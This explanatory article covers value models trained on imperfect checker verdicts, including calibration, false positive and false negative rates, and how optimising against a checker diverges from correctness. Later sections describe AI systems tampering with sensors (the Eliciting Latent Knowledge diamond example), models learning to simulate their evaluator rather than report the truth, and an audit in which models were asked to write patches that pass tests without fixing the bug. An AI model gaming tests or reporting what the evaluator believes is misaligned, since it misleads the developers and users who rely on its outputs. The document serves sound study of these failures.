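# Value models trained on imperfect pass/fail labels: calibration to the checker versus calibration to correctness

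## What does a value model predict, and who labels its training data?

A value model is a neural network that predicts how likely a language model's answer is to succeed. It takes a problem and a complete or partial answer, and outputs a number between 0 and 1. Developers use that number to pick the best of several answers, abandon unpromising attempts early, steer a search through possible solutions, or help train the language model. The language model that writes the answers is called the policy.

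Value models learn from past answers labeled as successes or failures. In mathematics and programming, training can take millions of answers, so an automatic procedure, the checker, usually labels them rather than people. The checker's pass or fail result, called the verdict, becomes the training label. Much of the literature calls the checker a "verifier" but also uses that word for trained scoring models.

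### From a problem to a label

Suppose the policy is asked for the probability of getting at least two heads in three tosses of a fair coin. It writes its answer token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one), with some randomness, so two attempts may differ. In one attempt, it counts eight possible outcomes, finds three with exactly two heads and one with three, and answers 1/2. In another, it leaves out the case of three heads and answers 3/8. The checker is an answer matcher, which extracts the final answer and compares it with the reference answer, 1/2, without checking the reasoning. It records a 1 for the first attempt and a 0 for the second.

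Now suppose the task is to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The policy writes a program that sorts the list and returns the middle element. The checker runs the program on unit tests, which are fixed inputs paired with expected outputs. The list 3, 1, 2 should give 2, and the list 9, 4, 4, 8, 5 should give 5. The program passes both tests, so the label is 1.

Other checkers run a formal proof through proof-checking software or ask a second language model to judge the answer. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, covers all of these types.

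The value model trains on the labelled answers, usually with cross-entropy loss. If the model predicts p, the loss is −ln p when the label is 1 and −ln(1 − p) when it is 0. Suppose the policy has so far written that three of the eight outcomes have exactly two heads, and that it goes on to include the remaining case in six continuations out of ten. Those six are labelled 1 and the other four 0. A prediction of 0.9 gives an average loss of 0.6 × 0.105 + 0.4 × 2.303 = 0.98, while a prediction of 0.6 gives 0.67, the lowest possible. In general, if a share q of the labels are 1s, the average loss −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p) is lowest at p = q. Cross-entropy therefore moves the model's output towards the frequency of passes, which is why one can read it as a probability.

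Real training data seldom contain many continuations of the same half-written answer, so the network has to generalise from similar half-written answers, each with a single label. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) proves that training with cross-entropy to predict the final label at every position recovers the probability of eventual success, provided the network is flexible enough to represent it.

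One could also skip the training, sample completions from every position and count how many pass, but this takes too much compute for long answers. *Cliff Tokens* (2026) estimates that sampling N completions at each position of a T-token answer requires roughly NT²/2 generated tokens. With 16 completions per position and a 10,000-token answer, that is 800 million tokens to score one attempt.

### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

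The same verdicts can train the policy. *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for training language models after their initial pretraining, named this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). RLVR uses a checker in place of the model of human preferences that supplied rewards in earlier reinforcement learning from human feedback. The policy samples answers, the checker marks them, and an update makes passing answers more likely and failing ones less likely. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 popularised the approach, and according to Gupta and Joshi it is now the basis of most open reasoning models. The reward costs little and needs no human annotation, and many researchers have assumed that it is hard to game.

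### The main kinds of predictor

The simplest predictor, usually called an outcome reward model, gives each finished answer a single score. These scores can be used for best-of-N, in which the policy writes N answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. They can also be used for weighted majority voting, which groups answers by their final result and adds up the scores in each group.

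A token-level value model gives an estimate after every token, so it can evaluate an unfinished answer. The estimate is a prediction of what the policy will do next, so it is specific to that policy. A weak model may be unable to finish a half-written proof that a strong model would complete nine times in ten.

Process reward models score an answer step by step. *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) lists three sources for the step labels: human experts, a judging language model, and Monte Carlo sampling. A Monte Carlo label is the share of completions sampled from a step that pass the checker, so if six of eight pass, the label is 0.75. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) explains that human experts label whether each step is valid on its own, whereas a continuation value is the chance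 that the policy reaches a correct answer from that step. The two can differ, and researchers disagree about which one to train on.

The last kind of predictor is the critic, a value network that Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, trains alongside the policy. The critic's prediction is a baseline that is subtracted from the reward. If the critic gives a half-written answer a 0.6 chance of passing, the policy gets a credit of 0.4 if the answer passes and −0.6 if it fails. This makes updates less noisy than raw rewards would. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unlocking the Critic* that under the settings common in reasoning work, the critic's target at every position is the final reward. An ideal critic therefore outputs the probability of success.

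Actual critics fall short of the ideal. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) reports that they distinguish one response from another but fail to track how the chance of success changes within a response. Li and colleagues also found the score cutoff that best separated right answers from wrong ones at each of nine checkpoints of one critic. The cutoff ranged from 0.462 to 1.082, even though a probability cannot exceed 1.

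Some training methods have no value model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to the same problem and uses the group's mean reward as the baseline. If six of eight answers pass, the mean is 0.75, so each pass scores 0.25 above the baseline and each failure 0.75 below it. GRPO divides these differences by the group's standard deviation and gives every token in an answer the same credit. If all the answers in a group pass or all fail, the differences are zero and the group's rewards don't change the policy.

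*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that open-source developers largely gave up critics after DeepSeek-R1 succeeded with GRPO, though interest in them has since revived. The paper's comparison, over more than 1,200 training runs, suggests that the better method depends on batch size. PPO, which uses a critic, generally led when each update used few sampled answers, and GRPO tended to catch up or overtake it as the batches grew. GRPO needed larger batches to do so on longer and more complex tasks.

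### Two recipes: Value-Guided Search and KARL

Wang and colleagues give the clearest step-by-step account of how to build a token-level value model. They began with 94,000 mathematics problems and removed those that were unsolvable or had answers a program could not check, which left about 50,000. Four DeepSeek models of different sizes wrote a total of 14 attempts at each problem. The researchers cut each attempt at four random places and had the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, finish the solution from each cut.

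Each problem then had 56 solutions. A program extracted the final answer from each, and the library math-verify compared it with the reference answer. Each solution received one of three labels: correct, incorrect, or incomplete because it ran past the length limit. The researchers then dropped the problems on which all 56 solutions had failed, about a tenth of the total, which left 2.5 million labelled solutions to about 45,000 problems.

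Every token of a completion gets the completion's final class as its label. If a solution of 9,000 tokens ends in the right answer, the target is "correct" at token 50, at token 5,000 and at the end, even if the text at token 5,000 was following a mistake that the policy later corrected. The cross-entropy argument still applies, so over many solutions the output at each position settles at the share that went on to pass. The researchers read the classifier's output for the "correct" class as the probability of success.

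That probability is the chance that one particular 1.5-billion-parameter model finishes within the length limit with an answer that math-verify accepts. It also depends on the training set, which excludes the hardest problems and so has a higher average success rate than the unfiltered problems would.

During search, the policy writes two continuations of each partial solution at a time, in blocks of 4,096 tokens, and the search keeps the more promising ones. A weighted majority vote then chooses the final answer. On four sets of competition problems, with a budget of 256 generations per problem, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy averaged 45.7% with this search, compared with 39.7% for plain majority voting over 256 answers and 19.4% for a single attempt.

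The same recipe applies to agents, systems that act in several steps and use tools. *KARL* (2026), from researchers at Databricks, describes an agent that answers questions by repeatedly searching and reading the retrieved documents. Its value model has four billion parameters and is trained with cross-entropy on a 0 or 1 label for the whole attempt. The label applies at every token the policy wrote, and the loss skips text returned by the search tool. At each step the policy proposes two continuations, and the system follows the one with the higher predicted success. With weighted voting over parallel searches, this method scored 70.4% on BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of questions that demand long searches. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) applies the same labelling to the written reasoning of robot-control models.

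### Calibration, and why it is not enough

A predictor is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, 70% of the answers it scores at 0.7 should succeed. Calibration depends on how success is defined, and for the models above, success means passing the checker.

Suppose a value model scores 100 finished answers, of which 60 pass, and uses only three scores.

| Predicted chance | Answers | Passed | Observed pass rate | Gap |
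|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

A reliability diagram plots the observed rate against the predicted rate. A perfectly calibrated model lies on the diagonal. This model falls below the diagonal at 0.9 and above it at 0.1, so it is overconfident at both ends. Expected calibration error (ECE), the main measure in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), is the average gap between the two rates, with each bin weighted by its share of the answers. Here it is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.08.

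A model that outputs 0.6 for every answer has an ECE of zero here, because all its predictions fall in one bin and the pass rate in that bin is also 0.6. On new answers the pass rate will vary a little, but the ECE will stay close to zero as long as the mix of problems and the policy stay the same. This constant model has a lower ECE than the three-score model, even though its scores can't be used to rank answers. *Random Forest Calibration* (2025) makes the same point about a classifier that always predicts the base rate.

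The Brier score is harder to satisfy in this way. It is the average squared difference between prediction and outcome, so lower is better. The three-score model gets 0.202 and the constant 0.240. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives the standard split of the score into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared calibration gap, which is 0.0095 for the three-score model. Resolution measures how far the bins' pass rates spread around the overall pass rate, and is 0.0475 for the same model. Uncertainty depends only on the overall pass rate, so it is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for both models. The constant model has a reliability of 0, which means perfect calibration, and a resolution of 0.

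AUROC measures how well the scores rank successes above failures, which ECE does not. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. The three-score model has an AUROC of 0.74, and the constant has 0.5, the same as guessing. AUROC does not measure calibration, so halving every score would ruin the calibration but leave the AUROC unchanged.

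A value model can act as a constant predictor within each problem if it distinguishes hard problems from easy ones and gives every attempt at a problem that problem's average pass rate. Its predictions can be calibrated and rank attempts well overall, but they are useless for choosing between two attempts at the same problem. Li and colleagues found something close to this early in a solution. After 256 tokens, their critic's overall AUROC was already 0.958, largely because it recognised difficulty, but its AUROC among attempts at the same problem started near chance and reached 0.84 only at 4,096 tokens. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained an agent to state its chance of success at each step and cut its ECE from 0.42 to below 0.12. Most of the gain came from predicting which tasks the agent would fail.

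ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Suppose half the answers in a bin have a prediction of 0.62 and pass 50% of the time, and the rest have a prediction of 0.68 and pass 80% of the time. The bin's average prediction and its pass rate are both 0.65, so it adds nothing to ECE. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) warns of this cancellation.

### Error rates of the checker

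All these measures use the checker's label, which can be wrong. For a list with an even number of elements, the median program from earlier returns one of the two middle elements instead of their average. Both tests used lists of odd length, so the program passed and received a label of 1, which is a false positive. In the coin problem, a false negative would occur if an attempt ended with 0.5 and the checker rejected it because it accepted only the characters "1/2".

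Counting such errors requires a better judgment than the checker's, either from experts or from a much stronger check, such as a far larger test suite. That judgment is the answer's adjudicated correctness. The definition of "correct" is also a choice, as Gupta and Joshi note. Someone who cares about valid reasoning will also count a right answer reached through flawed steps as a false positive.

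The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts, and the false negative rate is the share of correct answers that it rejects. Youden's index combines them as J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate. This equals the share of correct answers the checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. A perfect checker has J = 1, and one that accepts correct and wrong answers equally often has J = 0. If a checker accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of correct ones, J is 0.85.

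Anyone training on accepted answers will also want to know what share of them are wrong (the wrong share of passes). This share depends on the policy as well as the checker. Here are the same checker's results on 1,000 answers from each of three policies.

| Correct answers in 1,000 | Correct and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Wrong share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 855 | 10 | 1.2% |
| 400 | 380 | 60 | 13.6% |
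| 100 | 95 | 90 | 48.6% |

The false positive rate is 10% in every row, but nearly half of the weakest policy's passes are wrong because that policy produces so many wrong answers.

Papers use "false positive rate" for two different quantities. A reported rate of 14% may mean that the checker accepts 14% of wrong answers, or that 14% of the answers it accepts are wrong. Converting one into the other requires the policy's accuracy and the checker's false negative rate. Some papers instead report precision and recall, which are less ambiguous. Precision is one minus the share of accepted answers that are wrong, and recall is one minus the false negative rate.

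## What does a predicted chance of success mean when a checker supplies the labels?

A value model's output of 0.55 estimates how often the checker accepts answers of that kind, which is their pass probability. Their correctness probability is how often they are right. The two are equal if the checker never errs. Otherwise, the checker's false positive and false negative rates determine which is higher and by how much.

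### Training targets the pass probability

Squared error, the other common loss, has the same minimum as cross-entropy: the share of labels that are 1s. If a share q of the labels are 1s and the model outputs p, the average squared error is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The model's output affects only the first term, which is zero at p = q.

Gneiting and Raftery (2005) set out the general theory in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*. A scoring rule is strictly proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the true distribution of the outcome. Cross-entropy and squared error are both strictly proper, but the outcome is whatever the forecast is scored against. A forecaster scored against a faulty rain gauge does best by predicting the gauge's reading. Similarly, a value model's loss depends on the checker's verdict, not on what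 the designer meant by success.

Suppose 10% of answers of a certain kind are correct, but the checker accepts 23%. Against the checker's labels, a model that outputs 0.23 has an average squared error of 0.177 and a cross-entropy loss of 0.54, while one that outputs 0.10 has 0.194 and 0.61. Training on these labels would therefore move a model that started at 0.10, the true probability of correctness, toward 0.23.

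Papers often use the word "correctness" for the checker's verdict. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026), a paper on training language models to report their confidence, defines correctness as a match between the extracted answer and the reference answer. It notes that the Brier score is lowest when the reported confidence equals the expected value of that match. The mathematics is right, but it guarantees only a calibrated chance of matching the reference.

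### The formula and a running example

An answer can pass by being correct and accepted, or by being wrong and accepted. Adding the two gives

pass probability = (1 − false negative rate) × correctness probability + false positive rate × (1 − correctness probability)

Collecting the terms that contain the correctness probability leaves

pass probability = false positive rate + J × correctness probability

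where J is Youden's index. The relationship is much older than language models. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls it the classical misclassification relationship, and uses a 1978 estimator by Rogan and Gladen that works backwards from the share of positive results to the true share. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, use the same line to study reinforcement learning, written in terms of the share of wrong answers.

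Suppose a checker accepts 15% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of correct ones, so J = 0.80. Of 1,000 answers that each have a 0.10 probability of being correct, about 100 are correct, and the checker accepts 95 of those. It also accepts 135 of the 900 wrong ones, so 41% of the 230 answers that pass are correct. The table gives the same calculation for easier problems.

| Correctness probability | Pass probability | Difference | Correct, given a pass | Correct, given a failure |
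|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.23 | +0.13 | 41% | 0.6% |
| 0.50 | 0.55 | +0.05 | 86% | 6% |
| 0.90 | 0.87 | −0.03 | 98% | 35% |

With this checker, the pass probability ranges from 0.15 for answers that are certainly wrong to 0.95 for answers that are certainly correct. It equals the chance of being correct at 0.75, which is the false positive rate divided by the sum of the two error rates. A value model that has learned the pass probability overstates the chance of being correct below that point, by up to 0.15 on the hardest problems, and understates it above that point by at most 0.05.

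If an answer matcher never accepts a wrong answer but rejects 10% of correct ones, the probability of passing is 0.9 times the probability of being correct. The pass probability therefore understates every chance of correctness above zero, and the gap is largest on easy problems. If a test suite accepts every correct program and some wrong ones, the pass probability overstates the chance of correctness.

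A calibration test against the checker's verdicts doesn't reveal any of this. Suppose a value model scores equal numbers of answers from the three rows of the table and gives each its exact pass probability. Its expected calibration error is zero against the checker's verdicts but 0.07 against adjudicated correctness, the average of 0.13, 0.05 and 0.03.

The error rates in the formula are frequencies among answers that the value model cannot distinguish. They do not describe repeated checks of a single answer, since unit tests normally return the same verdict each time they run on the same program. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) proves the formula for error rates that differ from item to item. In that form it always holds, because it only adds the probability that an answer is correct and passes to the probability that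 it is incorrect and passes. Using one pair of rates for every item, as the table does, is an approximation. The paper also assumes that J is above zero for every item. Where J is zero, the pass probability equals the false positive rate and carries no information about correctness.

### Verdicts alone cannot reveal the gap

Suppose the checker accepts half of a large set of answers. If the checker is perfect, half of the answers are correct, but if it is the one in the running example, 43.75% are correct, because 0.15 + 0.80 × 0.4375 = 0.50. A larger sample would give a more precise estimate of the acceptance rate but would not help determine which of these cases is true.

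Looking at each problem separately does not show how often answers are correct either. Suppose one world has a perfect checker and three kinds of problem, with correctness probabilities of 0.23, 0.55 and 0.87. Another has the running example's checker and correctness probabilities of 0.10, 0.50 and 0.90. The pass rate for each kind of problem is the same in both worlds, so value models trained in them would be identical.

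If nothing is known about the checker's error rates, a pass rate of 0.50 is consistent with any share of correct answers from 0% to 100%. All the answers could be wrong if the checker accepts half of wrong answers, or all could be correct if it rejects half of correct ones. Separate evidence about the error rates narrows this range. If the false positive rate is at most 0.15 and the false negative rate is at most 0.05, between 41% and 53% of the answers are correct.

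Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, state the general result that the corruption parameters cannot be identified from corrupted labels alone, though some assumptions make it possible to estimate them. One such assumption is that the data include some items that are certainly wrong and some that are certainly right. In the running example, the wrong items would pass with probability 0.15 and the right ones with probability 0.95, so both error rates could be read from the lowest and highest observed pass probabilities. But the assumption is itself a claim about correctness. A lowest pass probability of 0.15 could come from problems the policy never solves and a checker that passes 15% of wrong answers, or from a perfect checker and problems the policy solves 15% of the time.

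The same difficulty arises when companies use a language model as a judge to monitor agents. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines judges that look for defects in conversations with transaction agents and miss about four in five defect patterns. If such a judge reports no defects, that result alone puts no upper limit on the true defect rate, because a judge that misses every defect would also report none. For a judge that flags 10% of cases, the paper calculates a true rate between 29% and 56%. The paper presents this as an order-of-magnitude illustration because the false alarm rates are assumed and the miss rate counts defect patterns rather than individual turns.

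Estimating correctness from verdicts therefore requires labels from a better source for some of the answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) uses human annotations to estimate the error rates and then inverts the formula. The inversion becomes unstable when J is small.

### When the ranking survives

Many uses of a value model depend only on the order of its scores. If the error rates are the same for all answers and J is positive, ranking answers by pass probability gives the same order as ranking them by probability of correctness. The difference between two pass probabilities is then J times the difference between the two correctness probabilities, so the checker in the running example shrinks every difference by a fifth.

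Measured performance still falls, because the test labels contain errors too. In their 2015 paper, Menon and colleagues show that, under constant rates,

AUROC against verdicts = (1 − a − b) × AUROC against correctness + (a + b)/2

where a is the wrong share of passes and b is the share of failures that are correct. If half of all answers are correct, the running example gives a = 0.136 and b = 0.056. A value model with a true AUROC of 0.90 then scores 0.82 against the verdicts. Even one that placed every correct answer above every wrong one would score only 0.90. The better of two value models still gets the higher score, so developers can compare them on verdicts as long as the constant-rate assumption holds.

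If the checker's error rates differ between programs, ranking them by predicted chance of passing can reverse their order by chance of being correct. Suppose the policy writes two programs, A and B, for the same task. Programs like A fail on inputs that the tests cover well, while programs like B fail on inputs that the tests mostly miss.

| | Correctness probability | False positive rate | False negative rate | Pass probability |
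|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| Program B | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.43 |

Program A is more likely to be correct than program B, but a value model that has learned the checker's pass probabilities perfectly scores B higher. More training data would make the model more likely to rank them this way. A system that samples many answers and keeps the highest-scoring one would tend to pick programs like B.

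Menon and colleagues (2016) show that even when error rates vary between items, the pass probability is above 0.5 exactly when the correctness probability is, provided each item's false positive and false negative rates are equal and below one half. No other threshold has this guarantee, and ranking answers by pass probability can still give a different order from ranking them by correctness probability. For example, an answer with a correctness probability of 0.90 and error rates of 0.30 passes 66% of the time, while one with a correctness probability of 0.80 and error rates of 0.05 passes 77% of the time.

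The paper also gives a condition that preserves the whole ranking. Roughly, errors must be most common on items whose probability of being correct is near one half and become rarer towards either end, and the false negative rate minus the false positive rate must not increase as that probability rises. This is a fair description of human annotators, who make most of their mistakes on borderline cases. It is less plausible for a test suite, whose mistakes depend on which inputs its author thought to include.

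Even when the order is right, any decision that uses the size of the number inherits the gap. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, point out that choosing the best of several answers needs no calibration, but that deciding how many answers to sample does. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the number of attempts needed for at least one success with probability C is

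log(1 − C) / log(1 − p)

Suppose a system must have a 95% chance of producing at least one correct answer, and the value model predicts a 0.23 chance of success on a problem. The formula gives 12 attempts. If the true probability of a correct answer is 0.10, as in the first row of the running example, 12 attempts have only a 72% chance of including a correct answer, and the system would need 29 to reach 95%.

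### Finished and unfinished answers

Once the policy has finished writing the median program from the previous section, the program is either correct for every list or it isn't, so a score of 0.55 reflects only the value model's limited ability to tell which. A better model, or a person with an hour to check the program, could move the estimate close to 0 or 1.

An unfinished answer is different because the policy has yet to choose the remaining tokens, partly at random. Park and colleagues define the answer's success probability as the chance that a given policy, continuing from that point, reaches a correct final answer. Even with perfect knowledge of the text so far, that probability would be somewhere between 0 and 1. They found that leading process reward models often overestimate it, especially for weaker policies and unfamiliar, difficult problems. They find this unsurprising, since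 the reward model's input does not identify the policy that will finish the answer.

The policy also affects the checker's error rates. Imagine two policies that each complete a half-written program correctly half the time. The first policy's wrong programs usually crash, and the tests accept only 2% of them. The second policy's wrong programs handle ordinary inputs but fail on rare ones, and the tests accept 40% of them. If the tests reject 5% of correct programs from either policy, the probability of passing is 0.485 under the first policy and 0.675 under the second, although the chance of a correct program is the same.

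Evidence suggests that a checker's error rate can change as the policy improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of a checker that works without a reference answer. As the model writing the answers got stronger, the share of wrong answers that the checker accepted rose from 32% to 83%. An error rate measured earlier on another model's answers may therefore be a poor guide to the current rate.

Monte Carlo labels have the same limitation. If 10% of the completions from a step are correct, the running example's checker gives them an average label of 0.23. Sampling 800 completions instead of 8 makes the label less noisy, but its expected value is still 0.23.

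### Three readings of "success"

In the coin problem from the previous section, an attempt might give the probability as 1/2 because there are two possibilities, at least two heads or fewer than two. The answer is correct and the answer matcher accepts it, but the reasoning is invalid, since it would also wrongly give 1/2 for at least three heads.

"Success" can mean that the checker accepted the answer, that the answer is correct, or that it is correct for valid reasons. Which of these a value model should predict depends on what someone will do with the prediction.

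Acceptance is the right target when the checker's verdict itself has consequences. The clearest case is the critic in reinforcement learning, whose output is a baseline for a reward that the checker decides. If answers have a 0.10 probability of being correct and a 0.23 probability of passing, a critic that output 0.10 would leave the policy with an average advantage of +0.13 instead of the ideal zero, and the updates would be noisier. Pass probability also matters when choosing training problems for GRPO. GRPO learns nothing from a group of identical verdicts, so a developer wants problems with a middling pass probability, whatever the correctness probability is. A contestant whose program is scored on a fixed set of hidden tests also has good reason to ask about acceptance.

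Correctness matters when someone will use the answer in cases the checker didn't test. For example, a deployed program will receive inputs that no test included. A person deciding whether to pay for an expert review wants to know the chance that the program is wrong, and a high pass probability can mislead them if the tests are weak.

Valid reasoning matters when the steps will be reused, for example when a tutor shows them to students or a developer trains the next model on them. It also matters when guessing is easy, as with multiple-choice questions, because a method that happened to give the right letter may fail on the next problem.

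Changing the definition of success changes the checker's error rates even though its verdicts stay the same. Suppose that 50 of 100 answers are correct, that ten of those 50 rest on flawed reasoning, and that the checker accepts 95% of correct answers whether or not the reasoning is valid. The running example's checker passes 55 of the 100. If success means a correct answer, the false positive rate is 15% and J is 0.80. If success also requires valid reasoning, there are 60 failures, and the checker accepts 17 of them on average: 7.5 wrong answers and 9.5 correct answers with flawed reasoning. The false positive rate rises to 28% and J falls to 0.67. The formula still gives a pass probability of 0.55, now as 0.283 + 0.667 × 0.40. A checker's published error rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition of success was used to measure it.

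### Is correctness more than another check?

A sceptic could reply that nobody ever observes correctness. When researchers say that a checker was wrong, they have compared it with a second check, which could also be wrong. On this view, the "correctness probability" is the probability of passing a more thorough checker, and a gap between verdicts and the truth is only a disagreement between two checks.

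The research literature gives the sceptic some support. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trains a policy on verdicts from a judging language model, using MBPP, a set of short Python tasks. It measures how often the judge errs by treating the results of the benchmark's unit tests as the ground truth. But those tests are known to be incomplete. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that extended them and found programs that passed the original suite but failed the longer one. The researchers inspected such programs and found that only about half were actually wrong. So the judge is checked against the unit tests, the unit tests against longer tests, and the longer tests against people's reading of the code, and there are mistakes at every stage.

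Some checks still deserve more trust than others, because in practice disagreements between a simple check and a careful one follow patterns that someone who understands the task can explain, rather than occurring at random. In an audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, whitespace and punctuation accounted for 93% of one answer matcher's failures on answers it was supposed to handle. If a rejected answer differs from the reference only by a space, anyone can predict that a careful reader will accept it, and no one who set the problem would object. In another study from their survey, a checker rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter.

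Formal proofs are a more instructive example because the checker is close to infallible. The proof assistant Lean can certify that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the intended problem. Gupta and Joshi report on an audit of five benchmarks that found some vacuous statements and others that were impossible to prove. Every proof of a vacuous statement passes, although a reader can see that the statement is not the intended problem. Correctness here depends on whether the statement matches the intended problem, which the checker doesn't measure.

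This makes correctness a useful target, although it still depends on judgment. Where experts who understand the task agree on which verdicts to overturn, a prediction of their judgment is a better guide to how an answer will serve its users than a prediction of the original verdict. The sceptic has a stronger case where the task is vague. If the instructions for the median program had not said what to do with lists of even length, returning the lower of the two middle elements would be one acceptable convention, and no further testing could show it to be wrong. A report of a correctness probability should therefore state who or what judged the answers, and a better judgment may later change the probability.

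### The comparison with "Eliciting Latent Knowledge"

The alignment paper *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) drew a similar distinction before checkers became the standard source of rewards. It describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system predicts what the security camera will show after a series of actions, and the system searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of those actions might produce good footage by tampering with the camera. The paper therefore considers adding a "reporter", a second output that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. Developers would train the reporter on cases simple enough for people to label.

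Two different reporters could do well in that training. The "direct translator" puts what the system has inferred about the room into human terms. The "human simulator" predicts what a person would believe after watching the footage. Their answers differ only where the footage would fool a person.

The paper notes that if the people who label the data ever make a mistake, training favours the human simulator because it reproduces the mistake. Likewise, in the squared errors calculated earlier, predicting the evaluator gives a lower loss than reporting the truth.

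Christiano and colleagues then set labelling mistakes aside, because they think there are plausible ways to keep them out of the training data and that the problem is hard enough without them. With perfect labels the two reporters have the same loss, and Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which one training would find. Value models in mathematics and code are in a worse position, since their labels usually do contain mistakes.

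Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turn the argument into theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In their code example, a model learns from an engineer's labels to predict whether programs are correct, and is then given programs whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to find. They call a model that gives the engineer's likely answer an "evaluation simulator". Under their first theorem on the subject, if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable model is an evaluation simulator. Under the second, if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that has no preference among equally capable models may still produce an evaluation simulator.

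Both results have limits. A "robustly capable" model behaves optimally under every change in the data. No real network does this, so an actual value model may fail to learn a rare checker mistake. The second theorem establishes that a simulator may result, but not how likely that is.

A value model is more sensitive to label errors than the models in these theorems because it outputs a probability rather than a single best answer. Suppose a model perfectly distinguishes correct programs from wrong ones, and the running example's checker errs at random, passing 95% of correct programs and 15% of wrong ones. A model that must output "pass" or "fail" would still output "pass" for every correct program and "fail" for every wrong one. A value model would learn to output 0.95 and 0.15, although the true probabilities of correctness are 1 and 0.

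A value model can misstate the chance that an answer is correct even when it has no more information about the answer than its checker has, because its labels come from the checker. In the diamond example, by contrast, the system has information that people lack, and the difficulty is getting it to report that information. The ordinary case is therefore easier to deal with. A developer who suspects that a test suite is weak can pay experts to examine a few hundred programs and compare their findings with the model's predictions. This doesn't work when the programs have faults that neither the experts nor any available test can find, which is the situation Christiano and colleagues had in mind.

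## How often do unit tests and answer checkers give the wrong label?

Unit tests and answer matchers both mislabel answers often enough to matter, but they tend to make different errors. Math answer matchers rarely accept wrong answers, but they reject roughly 7 to 14% of correct ones on common training sets. Unit tests accept many wrong programs, and the tests for large software projects also reject many correct ones. The published percentages are easy to misread because they have different denominators. For example, some are shares of accepted answers and others are shares of tasks.

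### Programs that fail only on untested inputs

HumanEval, a widely used set of 164 short Python tasks, has about ten tests per task. One task asks for the sorted common elements of two lists. ChatGPT's program sorted them correctly, but its last line converted the result to a set, which does not keep the order. The program still passed HumanEval's few simple tests. A value model trained on that label would learn that programs ending this way succeed.

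Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, caught this bug with EvalPlus, a tool that generates extra test inputs and compares each program's output with a reference solution's. EvalPlus raised the average number of tests per task to 764. Across 26 models, the extra tests cut the share of tasks passed by up to 19% with one sampled attempt per task, and by up to 29% when passing on any of 100 attempts was enough.

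The false positive rate in these results also depends heavily on the policy. GPT-4 passed the original tests on 145 tasks and the longer suite on 125. If the longer suite is the standard of correctness, 20 of the 145 accepted programs were wrong, or 14%. The original tests accepted those 20 out of 39 wrong programs in total, a false positive rate of 51%. For CodeGen-16B, a much weaker model, a similar share of accepted programs was wrong (19%), but the false positive rate was only 8% (10 of 120), because most of its wrong programs were bad enough for a handful of tests to catch.

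Those models are now obsolete, and current training uses larger tasks. The policy typically receives a software repository and an issue, which is a report of a bug or a missing feature. It responds with a patch, a set of changes to the code. The tests usually come from the developers who resolved the issue, and their patch serves as the reference fix.

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured how many of these test suites an attacker can exploit. Rajan asked Claude Sonnet 4 for patches that would pass the tests without solving the issue, then checked whether the patches that passed behaved like the reference fix. On 11 of 49 tasks (22.4%) from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that people had already screened, the tests accepted a patch that behaved differently. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the attacker, the figure was 57.8%. On R2E-Gym, a training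 set, it was between 2 and 4 of 16 tasks.

The first version of the audit, from June 2026, gave higher figures for Sonnet 4, which Gupta and Joshi quote as 28.5% for SWE-bench Verified and at least 25% for R2E-Gym. Rajan lowered the SWE-bench Verified figure after finding that three of the 14 supposedly vulnerable tasks had passed only with the reference fix itself. Even the revised figure may be too high, because a patch can differ from the reference and still be valid. Counting only differences on inputs described in the issue gives rates of 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5.

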